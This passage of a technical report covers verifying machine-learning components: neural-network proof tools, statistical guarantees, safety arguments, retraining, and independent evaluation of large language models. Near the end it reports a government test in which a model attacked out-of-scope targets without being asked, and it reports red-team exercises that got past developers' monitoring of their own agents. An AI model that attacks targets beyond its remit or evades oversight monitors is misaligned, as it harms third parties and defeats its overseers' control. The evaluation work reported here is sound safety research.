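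The tools start with a set of possible states, bound the controller's output, calculate where the machine could be after one step, and repeat. Any excess in one step's bound carries over into the next step's starting set. Suppose a car's position *x*, measured from the centre of its lane, is between −1 and 1 metre, and the controller changes it by *u* = −0.5*x* at each step. The distance from the centre halves every time, so after ten steps the car is within a millimetre of the centre. A tool that treats *x* and *u* as unrelated adds *u*'s range of ±0.5 to *x*'s range of ±1 and gets ±1.5 metres after one step. After ten steps, its bound is about ±58 metres, which contains the car's true position but is too wide to be useful.

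Better tools keep track of how the controller's output depends on the machine's state. CROWN-Reach, for instance, combines linear bounds on the network with polynomial approximations of the machine's motion. Each step still adds some error *e*. If the motion multiplies existing errors by a factor *L* at every step, the total after *k* steps is:

$$e + eL + eL^2 + \ldots + eL^{k-1} = e\,\frac{L^k - 1}{L - 1}$$

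If each step adds an error of one centimetre, the total error after 50 steps is about 10 centimetres when *L* is 0.9, but 11.6 metres when *L* is 1.1. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces reduces *e* but requires more calculations. Long periods are still difficult to verify for a machine whose motion magnifies small differences.

Some proofs avoid this accumulation by covering only one step. The verifiers look for a region of safe states and prove that a machine inside it will still be inside after the next step, so it stays there indefinitely. One VNN-COMP set contains 12 networks meant to define such regions for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools solved all 12 problems, proving six and refuting six.

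Every proof of this kind also relies on a mathematical model of the machine, which may differ from the machine itself. The ARCH-COMP controllers hold each command until the next decision, but immrax can only analyse a controller that reacts continuously, so its proofs cover a slightly different system. In a VNN-COMP set about the stability of a small drone, another neural network approximates the drone's motion. Two tools solved all 80 problems, but the proofs apply to the real drone only if someone also bounds the approximation's error.

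### False proofs

Even a method that is sound on paper can give wrong answers once someone has programmed it. These are the wrong answers in the regular tracks of the two competitions:

| Tool | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 437 | 2 |
| CORA | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 19 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 17 | 94 |
| PyRAT | 2 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 58 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 1 |
| Agate | – | 955 |
| SuperSimple | – | 14 |
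| ACT | – | 10 |
| Vibecheck | – | 0 |

The problems changed between the two years, and the counts include missing counterexamples, so the table does not show how often a tool reported a false proof. Agate's developer attributes its poor result to a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples, which waste time but are easy to detect.

A false claim that a property holds is more dangerous and harder to notice. The organisers usually don't know the right answers, so they penalise such a claim only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the transformer set, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. But ACT finished tenth overall, solved only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 problems and gave wrong answers on two other sets. Its transformer proofs may still be correct. Nobody refuted them, but that is weak evidence because the designers had already removed the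 pictures that a strong attack could break, so someone should check the proofs before relying on them.

One remedy is to plant counterexamples in the test networks. The α,β-CROWN team did this for a set called SoundnessBench, using counterexamples that ordinary attacks struggle to find. On the set's 60 problems, the team's own tool, α,β-CROWN, gave 59 correct answers and one wrong one. Vibecheck gave only 53 answers, all correct, and won the set because wrong answers carry a heavy penalty.

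Besides testing the tool in general with planted counterexamples, someone can check a particular result with a *proof certificate*. For a branch-and-bound proof, the certificate lists the cases and the inequalities that prove each one. In the small network from the previous section, one case assumes that *z₁* is negative. The certificate would record that the first ReLU then outputs zero, that the second outputs at most 0.5*z₂* + 1, and that *z₂* is at most 2. Together, these bounds show that *y* is at most 2. A separate program checks the arithmetic and whether the cases together cover every input.

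The checking program can be short because it does not search, and it can use exact fractions. But the certificate may be very long, since a proof with a million cases needs a million entries. Until certificates become common, verifiers can run two tools that share little code. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN would be a poor pair because both calculate their bounds with the same library.

### From the proved network to the one in the car

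A correct proof about a network applies to the car only if the car runs the calculation the proof covers. The two can differ first in rounding. Computers usually store a network's numbers with about seven significant digits, so adding them in a different order can change the result. For example, 16,777,216 + 1 is rounded to 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then leaves 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1.

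Processors add numbers in different orders, so hardware can change a verdict. Kaulen and colleagues observed counterexamples that violated a property on some hardware but not on others. For 2026, the organisers fixed the software that checks counterexamples and required every input to meet the stated conditions exactly. A counterexample whose output misses the violation threshold by at most 0.0001 still earns full points, but it does not count against a tool that claimed a proof.

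This compromise can leave contradictory answers unresolved. Among 50 cruise-control problems in the extended track, α,β-CROWN proved 34 properties, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each refuted 17. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one property counts as both proved and refuted. No tool lost points, which the tolerance would explain.

When PyRAT runs on an ordinary processor, its bounds remain sound despite rounding in its own calculations. To account for rounding on the car's computer, verifiers should also prove the property with a safety margin. If a braking command must not exceed 2.5, they could prove a limit of 2.4, then show that rounding on the car's computer can't change the output by more than 0.1.

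Compression changes the network more. The small network from the previous section never outputs more than 2. If a compressed version stores the weight of *x₁* in the first sum as 1.01 instead of 1, the maximum rises to 2.01. A proof that the output never exceeds 2 then no longer applies, although a limit of 2.5 still holds. It is safest to verify the compressed network itself. Alternatively, a recent version of NNV can analyse a network whose weights may vary within given ranges, which would cover the rounding of stored weights. Verifiers can also prove that the original and compressed networks agree, and the 2026 competition's format can express properties that involve several networks.

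Verifiers may also have to convert the network into a form their tool accepts. One competition set concerns networks that find records in a database. The original design uses a tree of networks in which the first network's output determines which one runs next. Tools could not handle this switch, so the designers trained a single larger network for the competition. A proof about the larger network does not apply to the tree. Conversion can also alter the property being checked. Under the first version of VNN-LIB, each developer wrote their own program to read the files, and these programs accepted slightly different syntax. VNN-LIB 2.0 comes with a formal grammar and shared reading programs, which should remove many of these differences. Engineers should run the original and converted networks on the same inputs and investigate any disagreement.

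The last gap is that a proof about the detector's input does not cover errors in the software that prepares the camera's picture. If a preparation step is simple enough, verifiers can add it to the network as another layer. Resizing, for example, is usually a weighted average of neighbouring pixels.

The competition's sentence filter, for example, sorts sentences into two classes using 30 numbers that a language model produces for each one. The proofs cover boxes around the numbers for a sentence and its rewordings, but not the language model. A new rewording may fall outside the box, and some of the 662 counterexamples may be combinations of numbers that no sentence produces.

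Proofs cover a much narrower range of conditions when they include the camera. Another set of 100 problems uses a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room to calculate how each pixel could change when the camera moves. Three tools solved 99 of them, but the movements are about a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, far less than a car's camera shakes on any road.

### Guarantees that allow a small chance of error

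Some methods accept a small probability of error in exchange for handling larger networks. *Randomised smoothing* requires only the ability to run the network. The developers replace the original classifier *f* with a smoothed version *g*, which adds random noise to many copies of the image and gives the most common answer:

$$g(x) = \text{the class } c \text{ that maximises } P\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

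Here *η* is independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation *σ* in every pixel value. If the most common answer has a probability of at least *p*, where *p* is above one half, then *g* gives the same answer for every image within a distance *R* of *x*:

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With *σ* = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 and *p* = 99%, *R* is about 0.58.

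Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a large network, so the testers estimate it by sampling. If 688 noisy copies all get the same answer, the testers can claim with 99.9% confidence that *p* is at least 99%. Even if 100,000 copies all agreed, *R* would rise only to about 0.95.

The guarantee applies only if the car runs the smoothed classifier. With 100 noisy copies per frame and 30 frames a second, the network has to run 3,000 times a second. It also has to recognise signs through the noise, which usually lowers its accuracy. For a 32 × 32 colour picture, a distance of 0.58 allows every pixel value to change by about 2.7 brightness steps out of 255. Spread over a high-definition frame, the same distance allows less than a tenth of a step per value. Smoothing therefore makes large networks tractable to verify, but the property it proves is no closer to robustness against rain.

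*Conformal prediction* gives a guarantee about new cases instead of disturbed copies of one image. The testers run the finished model on *n* labelled cases and calculate an error score *s* for each, such as the distance in metres between a sign's reported and true positions. They choose an acceptable error probability *α* and sort the scores from smallest to largest. The limit *q* is the score in position *k*:

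$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil, \qquad P(s_{\text{new}} \le q) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The brackets mean rounding up. The guarantee holds because a new case drawn in the same way is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the combined ranking. With 999 signs and an *α* of 5%, *k* is 950. If the 950th smallest error is 0.9 metres, the next sign's error will be at most 0.9 metres with at least 95% probability.

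The calculation takes little compute and works for any model, but the new cases must come from the same conditions as the old ones. The 95% is also an average over all signs, so if fewer than 5% of signs appear in fog, the detector could misplace every foggy sign and the guarantee would still hold. For an *α* of 1 in 1,000, the testers need at least 999 cases, so demonstrating a very low failure rate still takes many cases, as it usually does.

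NNV and its successor n2v offer conformal prediction for networks and input sets too large for their other methods. This method samples disturbed inputs and estimates a range that should contain nearly all outputs. If the network fails on a millionth of the permitted disturbances, 1,000 random samples will miss the failure 99.9% of the time, although an attack might find it quickly. This guarantee may be adequate against random sensor noise, but not against someone who deliberately alters a sign. VNN-COMP scores both these statistical results and proofs as "holds".

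### Where a proof is worth the effort

For cameras, the evidence largely supports sceptics who argue that proofs suit only small networks and narrow properties. The competition's successes with large image networks concern slight changes to individual pictures, and Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that verification methods still can't handle the very large networks used in many real applications. A carmaker checking a stop-sign detector will probably learn more from photographing additional signs in fog than from spending its verification budget on proofs about small pixel changes.

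But some small networks have important uses, and verifying them has become much faster. Reluplex took hours per network, on average, to check the first ACAS Xu property. In 2026, PyRAT proved it for each of the 45 networks in less than three seconds. Verifiers can now recheck such a network every time its developers retrain it.

The properties can also be useful in themselves. Collins Aerospace supplied the competition's networks for estimating how long an aircraft part will last. The properties checked include robustness, monotonicity, and limits on the estimate for given ranges of sensor readings. An engineer can relate these properties to maintenance decisions much more easily than a bound on pixel changes. Seven tools solved all 62 problems for these networks.

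This favours designs that give the most critical decisions to small components. In the stop-sign example, a perception contract limits the proof to braking, which a small network or a fixed rule could control. Engineers could also verify a small monitor that slows the car when visibility drops. Neither proof helps if the detector misses the sign in clear weather.

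## Accepting the results or returning to data and requirements

After the verifiers finish their tests and proofs, someone has to decide whether the stop-sign detector goes into the car. Under AMLAS, the verifiers should support that decision with an argument that states, as a separate claim, each condition their results depend on.

### The verification argument

The argument is a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing safety cases. The main claim sits at the top, narrower claims support it, and the lowest claims rest on evidence. In the version by Paterson and colleagues, the top claim is that the model satisfies one particular safety requirement. Applied to the stop-sign detector, the supporting claims might look like this:

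| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The verifiers worked independently of the developers | Verification log | A developer scored an early model on the same recordings |
| The model met the requirement on the test data | Score for each approach to a sign | The scoring program skips frames without a box |
| The test data are sufficient for the intent of the requirement | Number of approaches in each combination of conditions | No recordings of fog after dark |
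| The test platform represents the car's computer | Outputs of both computers for the same frames | The car uses less precise parameters |
| The model has the stated formal properties | Results from a proof tool | The tool returns "unknown" |
| The formal model represents the real network and its surroundings | Comparison of the original and converted networks | The proof leaves out the image processing |

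The independence claim is always necessary. Beyond that, the verifiers need the three claims about testing, the two about proof, or all five.

A measured detection rate is of little use without evidence that the test data cover the conditions in which the model will operate. Suppose the detector finds signs in 97% of frames, but the testers have no recordings of fog after dark. The 97% figure is correct, but it doesn't support releasing a car that will drive on foggy nights. The verifiers can collect the missing recordings or exclude foggy nights from the operating domain.

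The weak point of the method is that AMLAS does not specify how many recordings would make test data sufficient, so an assessor has to judge. A box labelled "test results" looks the same in the diagram whether it stands for 50 approaches or 5,000, so the assessor should check the log before relying on the diagram.

### Pass, inconclusive and fail

Suppose the detector may miss no more than 5% of signs in each condition, and the testers have 200 independent approaches in fog. If they require 95% confidence before declaring either a pass or a failure, the possible results are:

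| Signs missed | Result |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | Pass |
| 5–15 | Inconclusive |
| 16 or more | Fail |

Missing eight of 200 signs, or 4%, is weak evidence that a detector meets the limit, because a detector with a true miss rate of 5% would do at least as well in about a third of such tests.

The verifiers have to show that the model meets the requirement, so an inconclusive result does not count as a pass. Hawkins and colleagues advise adding verification data when a test is inconclusive. The amount needed can be large. If the detector's true miss rate is 4%, the testers need about 2,700 foggy approaches to have an 80% chance of showing that it is below 5%. As in any test, they should set the new pass mark before they start.

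An inconclusive result is easy to mistake for a pass or a failure. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to models that learn by trial and error. Its example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide with an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions.

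| Test | Trials | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' internal test | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Verifiers' test, random starts | 500 | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Verifiers' test, starts near an obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues treat the results from random starts as a pass and those from starts near an obstacle as a failure. They recommend returning to stage 3 to reconsider the training and test plans. Their example does not go on to retrain the vehicle.

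The verifiers were right to try difficult starts, since the random ones showed no sign of the problem. But none of the three tests shows conclusively whether the vehicle meets the 60% limit. A vehicle that reaches its goal in exactly 60% of missions would score 57.6% or less in 250 trials about a quarter of the time. The limit on unsafe zones is also ambiguous. It seems to apply to every mission, but the test results are averages, and many missions could exceed 20 steps even with an average of 15.51. It would be sensible to clarify that requirement and run more trials before retraining anything.

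### Finding the cause of a failure

When the result is a clear failure, the team has to find the cause before deciding where to return. It makes sense to start with the cheapest checks:

| Question | Check | Return if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is the test wrong? | Relabel the failures and a sample of the passes; score them with a second program | Repair the test and run it again |
| Is the requirement ambiguous or wrong? | Work through some failures with a safety engineer | Rewrite the requirement |
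| Do failures cluster where training data are thin? | Compare failures and training cases by condition | Collect data and retrain, if a learning curve supports it |
| Is the requirement infeasible with these inputs? | Ask people to do the task from the same images | Change the requirement, the sensor or the operating domain |

If none of these returns produces a model that passes, the remaining option is to abandon it.

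A scoring rule can count a correct detection as a failure. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians, gives an example. The testers counted a detection as false if its overlap with the labelled box, measured as IoU, was below 0.5. In one image, the detector found a pedestrian for whom braking would have been correct, but the detection scored only 0.3, probably because a single stray pixel below the arm had made the labelled box much larger.

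Ambiguous requirements can look precise. Pérez-Castán, Pérez Sanz and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Assurance Analysis for Further Certification Process of Machine Learning Techniques*, studied a model that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close. They allowed its performance to vary by no more than "5–10%" on unseen data and found a variation of up to 8%, which is acceptable if the limit is 10% but not if it is 5%.

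A *learning curve* helps to show whether more data would solve the problem. The developers train the same kind of model on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of their foggy recordings, then measure the miss rate of each version on their internal test data. They don't need any new recordings for this. The miss rate *e* often follows a curve of roughly this form, where *n* is the number of training cases:

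$$e(n) = c + a\,n^{-b}$$

The constants *a* and *b* describe how quickly the rate falls, and *c* is the floor that it approaches. Here are two invented curves that end at the same miss rate:

| Foggy approaches in training | Misses, first curve | Misses, second curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47% | 34% |
| 100 | 36% | 26% |
| 200 | 27% | 22% |
| 400 | 20% | 20% |

In the first curve, each doubling of the data removes a quarter of the misses. If that continued, the detector would reach a 5% miss rate after about 11,000 approaches. In the second, the improvement halves each time, from 8 points to 4 to 2, so the miss rate is approaching a minimum of about 18%, and more photographs of the same kind would waste money.

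Extrapolating from 400 approaches to 11,000 is risky. The developers could first collect another 400 and check whether the miss rate falls to about 15%, as the first curve predicts.

### Working through a failure in fog

Suppose the detector misses 80 of the 200 foggy approaches, far more than the 16 that count as a failure. The testers first recheck the labels. For 12 of the misses, the labellers had relied on an old map and marked a sign that the council had since removed. The testers delete those cases, then check a sample of the passes and find no errors. The detector still fails the corrected test, with 68 misses in 188 approaches, or 36%.

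The testers then sort the results by visibility and ask the developers how many recordings of each kind were in the training data:

| Visibility | Test approaches | Signs missed | Approaches in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 m or more | 110 | 1 | 380 |
| 100–350 m | 60 | 50 | 18 |
| Below 100 m | 18 | 17 | 2 |

The failures cluster where there is little training data. The lack of data may have caused them, but so may thick fog, which hides more of the sign. The results in the table fit both explanations.

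To separate them, the testers show the frames to people who have not seen the same places in clear weather. Suppose they find nearly all the signs 80 metres away when visibility is above 100 metres, and very few when it is lower. When visibility is between 100 and 350 metres, the information is in the picture but the detector fails to use it, so the developers should collect recordings in such fog and retrain. If the learning curve flattens above 5%, they should suspect the picture size. With a 60-degree field of view, a sign 75 centimetres wide and 80 metres away covers about 16 of the 1,920 pixels across a high-definition frame. If the software shrinks the frame to 640 pixels across before detection, the sign covers only 5.

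When fog cuts visibility below 100 metres, more photographs are unlikely to help, and this camera probably cannot meet the requirement. The team can add another sensor, change what the car does in such fog, or keep it off the road.

In thin fog, the detector missed once in 110 approaches, which is good enough to pass. However, the testers chose the 350-metre boundary after seeing the results, which may have made the detector look better than it is. They should confirm the result with new recordings before the carmaker relies on it.

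### Changing the requirement or the operating domain

A team can make almost any model pass by weakening the requirement. For example, it could raise the limit on missed signs in fog from 5% to 40% because the detector missed roughly 40%. A change is justified only if the new limit comes from an analysis of the hazard, regardless of the model's score.

For example, the 80-metre requirement assumes a speed of 20 metres per second. A car that slows to 14 metres per second can stop for a sign that the detector first recognises 46 metres away, according to the stopping-distance calculation from the fog sweep. The requirement in fog could therefore be reduced to 46 metres, and the same model might then pass at 200 metres' visibility without retraining.

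The new requirement needs its own hazard analysis, because a car that slows down in fog may be hit from behind. Someone other than the developers should approve the requirement, preferably someone who would be accountable for an accident and has no stake in the launch date. The record should include the old requirement, the new one and the test result that prompted the change. An assessor can then ask whether the safety engineers would have accepted the new requirement before they saw that result.

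Sometimes a necessary requirement is missing. Pérez-Castán and colleagues set no requirement about time for their conflict predictor, then found that its performance varied with when it made the prediction. Good average performance doesn't ensure that a controller gets a reliable warning at the particular moment it is needed. The remedy is to return to stage 2 and set limits for different warning times, which may show that the model needs retraining.

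Narrowing the operating domain leaves the requirement unchanged and removes the conditions in which the model fails. It works only if something keeps the system from operating in those conditions. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car's pedestrian detector meant for daylight. The car measures the light and returns control to a human driver when it drops below a set level.

A fog monitor could do the same below 350 metres of visibility, but the threshold needs a margin. If the instrument can read 20% too high, the monitor has to react at a reading of 420 metres. If the driver needs ten seconds to take over, the car travels another 200 metres at 20 metres per second, so the margin must also cover fog that thickens over that distance.

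The monitor needs verification too. In the worked example, the detector misses 67 of the 78 signs (86%) when visibility is below 350 metres. If the monitor fails to detect such fog one time in 50, the car still misses about 1.7% of the signs in those conditions. That meets a 5% limit, provided the monitor does not tend to fail in the thickest fog.

### What testers may reveal

The developers can't repair a detector if they are told only that it failed, but the verification images no longer provide an independent test once the developers have them. The testers can usually describe the conditions in which the detector failed without identifying any image. If they report that it misses most signs when visibility is below 350 metres, for example, the developers know which recordings to collect.

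If the developers cannot reproduce the failure from such a description, the testers may have to hand over some of the failed cases. Those cases then become development data, so passing them later proves very little. The same is true of counterexamples from a proof tool, but a proof over the whole input set is still useful when the developers know the old counterexample, because it also covers every other input.

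Removing only the failed cases biases the rest of the test. If the testers hand over the 68 missed approaches and keep the other 120, all of which the old detector passed, a new version trained in much the same way will pass nearly all of those 120 too, even if it is no better in fog. The testers need a new sample of foggy approaches, drawn in the same way as the first.

The problem can arise wherever a company installs its model. Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, interviewed a manufacturer whose model helps radiologists read mammograms. The manufacturer runs the current model at each new screening site and, if it performs poorly, recalibrates it with data from that site. Returning to the data is sensible here, but the images used for recalibration can no longer show how well the new version works at the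 site, so the manufacturer needs images from other patients there.

### Repeated attempts on the same test

Even with fresh data every time, repeated attempts favour the developers. If each of ten inadequate models has an independent 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is:

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

Testers can reduce the risk of eventually accepting an inadequate model by limiting the number of attempts and making each test stricter. If they allow ten attempts and want at most a 5% chance of accepting any inadequate model, each test can have at most a 0.5% chance of wrongly accepting one. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, each test then needs 5,296 cases without a failure, instead of the 2,995 needed for a single test at 5%.

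This stricter test works even on a single set of hidden data if the testers say only "fail" until a model passes. The developers receive the same reply after every failure, so they cannot use the replies to fit the next model to the hidden cases. If the testers report a score to the nearest per cent, there are about 100 possible replies to each attempt. Before the tenth attempt, there could be about 100⁹ different sequences of replies, each leading the developers to a different model, and no practical test is strict enough to allow for all of them. Describing the failing conditions also reveals information about the hidden data, which is a reason to replace the data for those conditions.

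*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to answer many questions from one hidden data set. A program compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the hidden data. If the scores are close, the program returns the training score, which the developers already know. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden score with random noise added, which it can do only a fixed number of times.

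The researchers tested this on artificial data with random labels, so no model could be right more than half the time. When they repeatedly used an ordinary hidden set to choose among 10,000 input variables, the resulting model appeared to be about 63% accurate. The reusable version gave the correct figure of about 50%. The noise it adds is a drawback in safety work, because the noise must be much smaller than the failure rate being measured. The method therefore seems better suited to the developers' internal test data than to the final verification.

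Evidence from image recognition suggests that repeated testing may do less harm than this. Developers had compared models on the same public ImageNet test images for years. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new images was 11 to 14 percentage points lower, but the models ranked in nearly the same order. If developers had gradually fitted their models to the old images, the newer models would have lost more accuracy than the older ones, and they did not. Recht and colleagues think accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder.

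This is reassuring for ranking models but less so for setting a pass mark, because an unnoticed difference in how people selected the images moved the scores by more than ten points. A verification set with 200 foggy approaches is also far smaller than ImageNet's test set and easier to fit by accident. Testers should still collect fresh data after a failure, especially for the conditions they described to the developers.

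### Retraining and its results

TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway, is the case with the clearest results before and after a return to data and requirements. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the plane's distance and angle from the centreline, and an ordinary controller does the steering. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) describes how a team at Berkeley tested the system in a flight simulator, at first without knowing which images Boeing had used for training.

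The team simulated over 4,000 30-second runs with random starting positions, weather and times of day. The plane had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there. It did so in 55% of the runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

To find out which component was at fault, the team replaced the network's estimates with the plane's true position and repeated the failed runs. All of them succeeded, so the controller was not at fault. Plots of the results showed that the system did badly in the early morning and where a second runway crossed the first and hid its markings. It was also erratic on clear afternoons, which was surprising because the pictures were bright. The team noticed that the plane's shadow moved across the picture at those times. When they switched off shadows in the simulator and changed nothing else, the erratic behaviour disappeared, which is much better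 evidence of a cause than a cluster of failures.

The team then generated new training sets, each the same size as the original, and retrained the network:

| Training data | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| New, random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| New, evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| New, with extra images of the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

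The last version did better at the crossing but worse on the rest of the runway. A further experiment showed more strongly the risk of concentrating on known failures. The team took the version that had reached 82%, enlarged its training and validation sets by 20% and continued training. It improved to 85% with more images of random conditions, stayed at 82% with images from the conditions in which it failed most, and fell to 73% with images of the crossing alone.

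These gains came from a simulator that produced both the training and the test scenes, and the same team found the faults, retrained the network and retested it. An independent test on a real runway might well show a smaller improvement. Fremont and colleagues also point out that a 14% failure rate is clearly too high for a safety-critical system, although TaxiNet was only a prototype.

### Adding a component instead of retraining

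A team can also leave the model unchanged and add a component that catches its errors. SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake described earlier, combines a pedestrian detector with a second network that rejects objects unlike those in the training data. One company led the detector's development, and engineers from another verified it with figures not used in its development: a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker.

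The detector alone failed one requirement. It could make false detections in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres, but it made them in 0.21%. With the second network, the rate was only 0.015%. The price was that missed pedestrians within 50 metres rose from 0.18% to 3.2%, still below the limit of 7%, and the verifiers concluded that the system met all its requirements. (The second network was part of the design from early on, so these figures compare the system with and without it. They don't show a model before and after a return.)

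The results by group are less reassuring. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* examines children as the most troublesome group and shows that the system meets the limits for them. But about 92% of the additional misses involve the construction worker, and the training data contained no construction workers. All the additional misses occurred within 50 metres. If a third of the images at that range show him, as the totals suggest, the complete system misses him in about 8% of them, so it would fail the 7% limit for construction workers while passing it on average. A network that rejects unfamiliar objects will tend to reject unfamiliar-looking people too, so this result seems a good reason to return to data collection.

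### Checking a repaired model

After any change to the model, the verifiers have to repeat the tests in every condition, because a change that improves detection in fog can worsen it in clear weather. Suppose retraining cuts the detector's miss rate in fog from 40% to 10% but raises it in clear weather from 2% to 3%. If 2% of driving takes place in fog and the rest in clear weather, the overall miss rate rises from 2.76% to 3.14%. Whether the retrained detector is safer depends on how dangerous a missed sign is in each condition.

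*Network repair* tries to avoid such damage by changing as few parameters as possible. In a typical network, the last layer multiplies a list of values *h(x)* by a set of weights *w* for each class to produce a score. To correct an image that the network mistakes for a give-way sign, the repair program requires:

$$w_{\text{stop}} \cdot h(x) > w_{\text{give way}} \cdot h(x)$$

If the earlier layers stay fixed, *h(x)* is a list of known numbers, and the condition is linear in the weights. A solver can then look for the smallest weight change that corrects every listed image. If it finds one, the network is certain to classify those images correctly, but it may still fail on other images of the same sign, and the change can affect images that the network used to classify correctly.

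Repairing a network can change outputs that were already correct. In the small network from the proof examples, the output *y* reaches 2. If the limit were 1.5, multiplying both output weights by 0.75 would enforce it, but for the input (0.5, 0), *y* would fall from 1 to 0.75. Subtracting ReLU(*y* − 1.5) from the output would enforce the same limit and leave every output up to 1.5 unchanged. This works because any output above 1.5 is known to be faulty, but no such rule identifies a missed stop sign.

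An earlier proof sometimes still holds after a repair. The outputs of the two ReLUs in that network are never negative and never add up to more than 2. If a repair raises each output weight from 1 to at most 1.25, *y* stays at or below 2.5, so a requirement that *y* not exceed 2.5 needs no new proof. This reasoning no longer applies if the repair changes the first layer. The verifiers can still try the old counterexamples on the new network, which takes almost no time, and then reuse the list of cases from the old branch-and-bound proof. They recalculate the bound for each case and split only the cases where it is now too high. This can save a lot of work if the original search took hours. If a proof takes only seconds, as many now do for ACAS Xu, starting again is simpler.

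## Independent testing of large general-purpose models

A carmaker can keep a stop-sign detector off foggy roads until its developers repair it. The developer of a large language model, a network trained on text to write and follow instructions, has far less control over where people use it. The same model may draft a contract, advise a patient or work as an agent, running programs and using websites for hours with little supervision.

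Paterson and colleagues exclude large general-purpose models from AMLAS. They hold that a safety claim makes sense only for a particular system with its own environment and hazards. A general-purpose model is used in thousands of systems, many of which don't exist yet when testing starts.

### Where the method weakens

A general-purpose model has no bounded operating domain, so testers can't draw a random sample of future use or list the conditions to cover. A good score on a thousand coding problems is weak evidence that the model gives good legal advice. Reweighting the results doesn't help, because nobody knows what share of use each task will have.

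Exact requirements are scarce too. The stop-sign requirement gives a percentage and a distance, whereas developers of the most capable models (often called frontier models) mostly set broad thresholds for dangerous capabilities. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a threshold that is reached when AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Someone still has to decide how to measure progress and how much of it to credit to AI.

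Keeping the test data separate from the training data is also harder. Developers train language models on text from much of the public internet, so a published test may well be in the training data, along with its answers. Deleting exact copies does not remove translations or forum discussions of the same problems. Testers can write new problems and keep them secret, but if they send them to a model on the developer's computers, the developer may then have a copy.

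Proofs can't fill the gap, since the existing ones about transformers cover small calculations inside a model and not whether its advice is safe.

### What outside evaluators do

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is among the best-known outside evaluators. It gets most of its funding from philanthropies, and the major AI companies give it free computing credits but no money, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*

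Evaluators may get little time to test a model. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 through an API, a connection for sending it tasks remotely. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It ran five sets of tasks, including a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly. METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit, and METR approved the final text.

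To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model and a "railfree" version from OpenAI, along with access to the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and answers to a questionnaire about risks. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. Both sides understood informally that the review was only for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

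METR also reviews developers' own safety arguments. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) worked from an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the model. In an earlier review, METR received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. Such reviews are closer to an AMLAS assessor's work, because the reviewer checks whether the evidence supports each claim.

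Evaluators can also test the safeguards around a model. METR's *Updates* list two such exercises in 2026, each lasting three weeks. In one, a METR employee tried to get past some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents, and in the other, staff from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. The York method is better suited to a monitor than to the model being monitored, because engineers can state which actions the monitor must flag and count how many it misses.

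Governments also test models. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked out-of-scope targets without being asked in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers chose the conditions, so these rates don't show how often a customer would see such an attack.

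### Three estimates for one model

METR usually expresses a model's ability as a *time horizon*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The evaluators time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks and fit a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the horizon, the curve has roughly this form:

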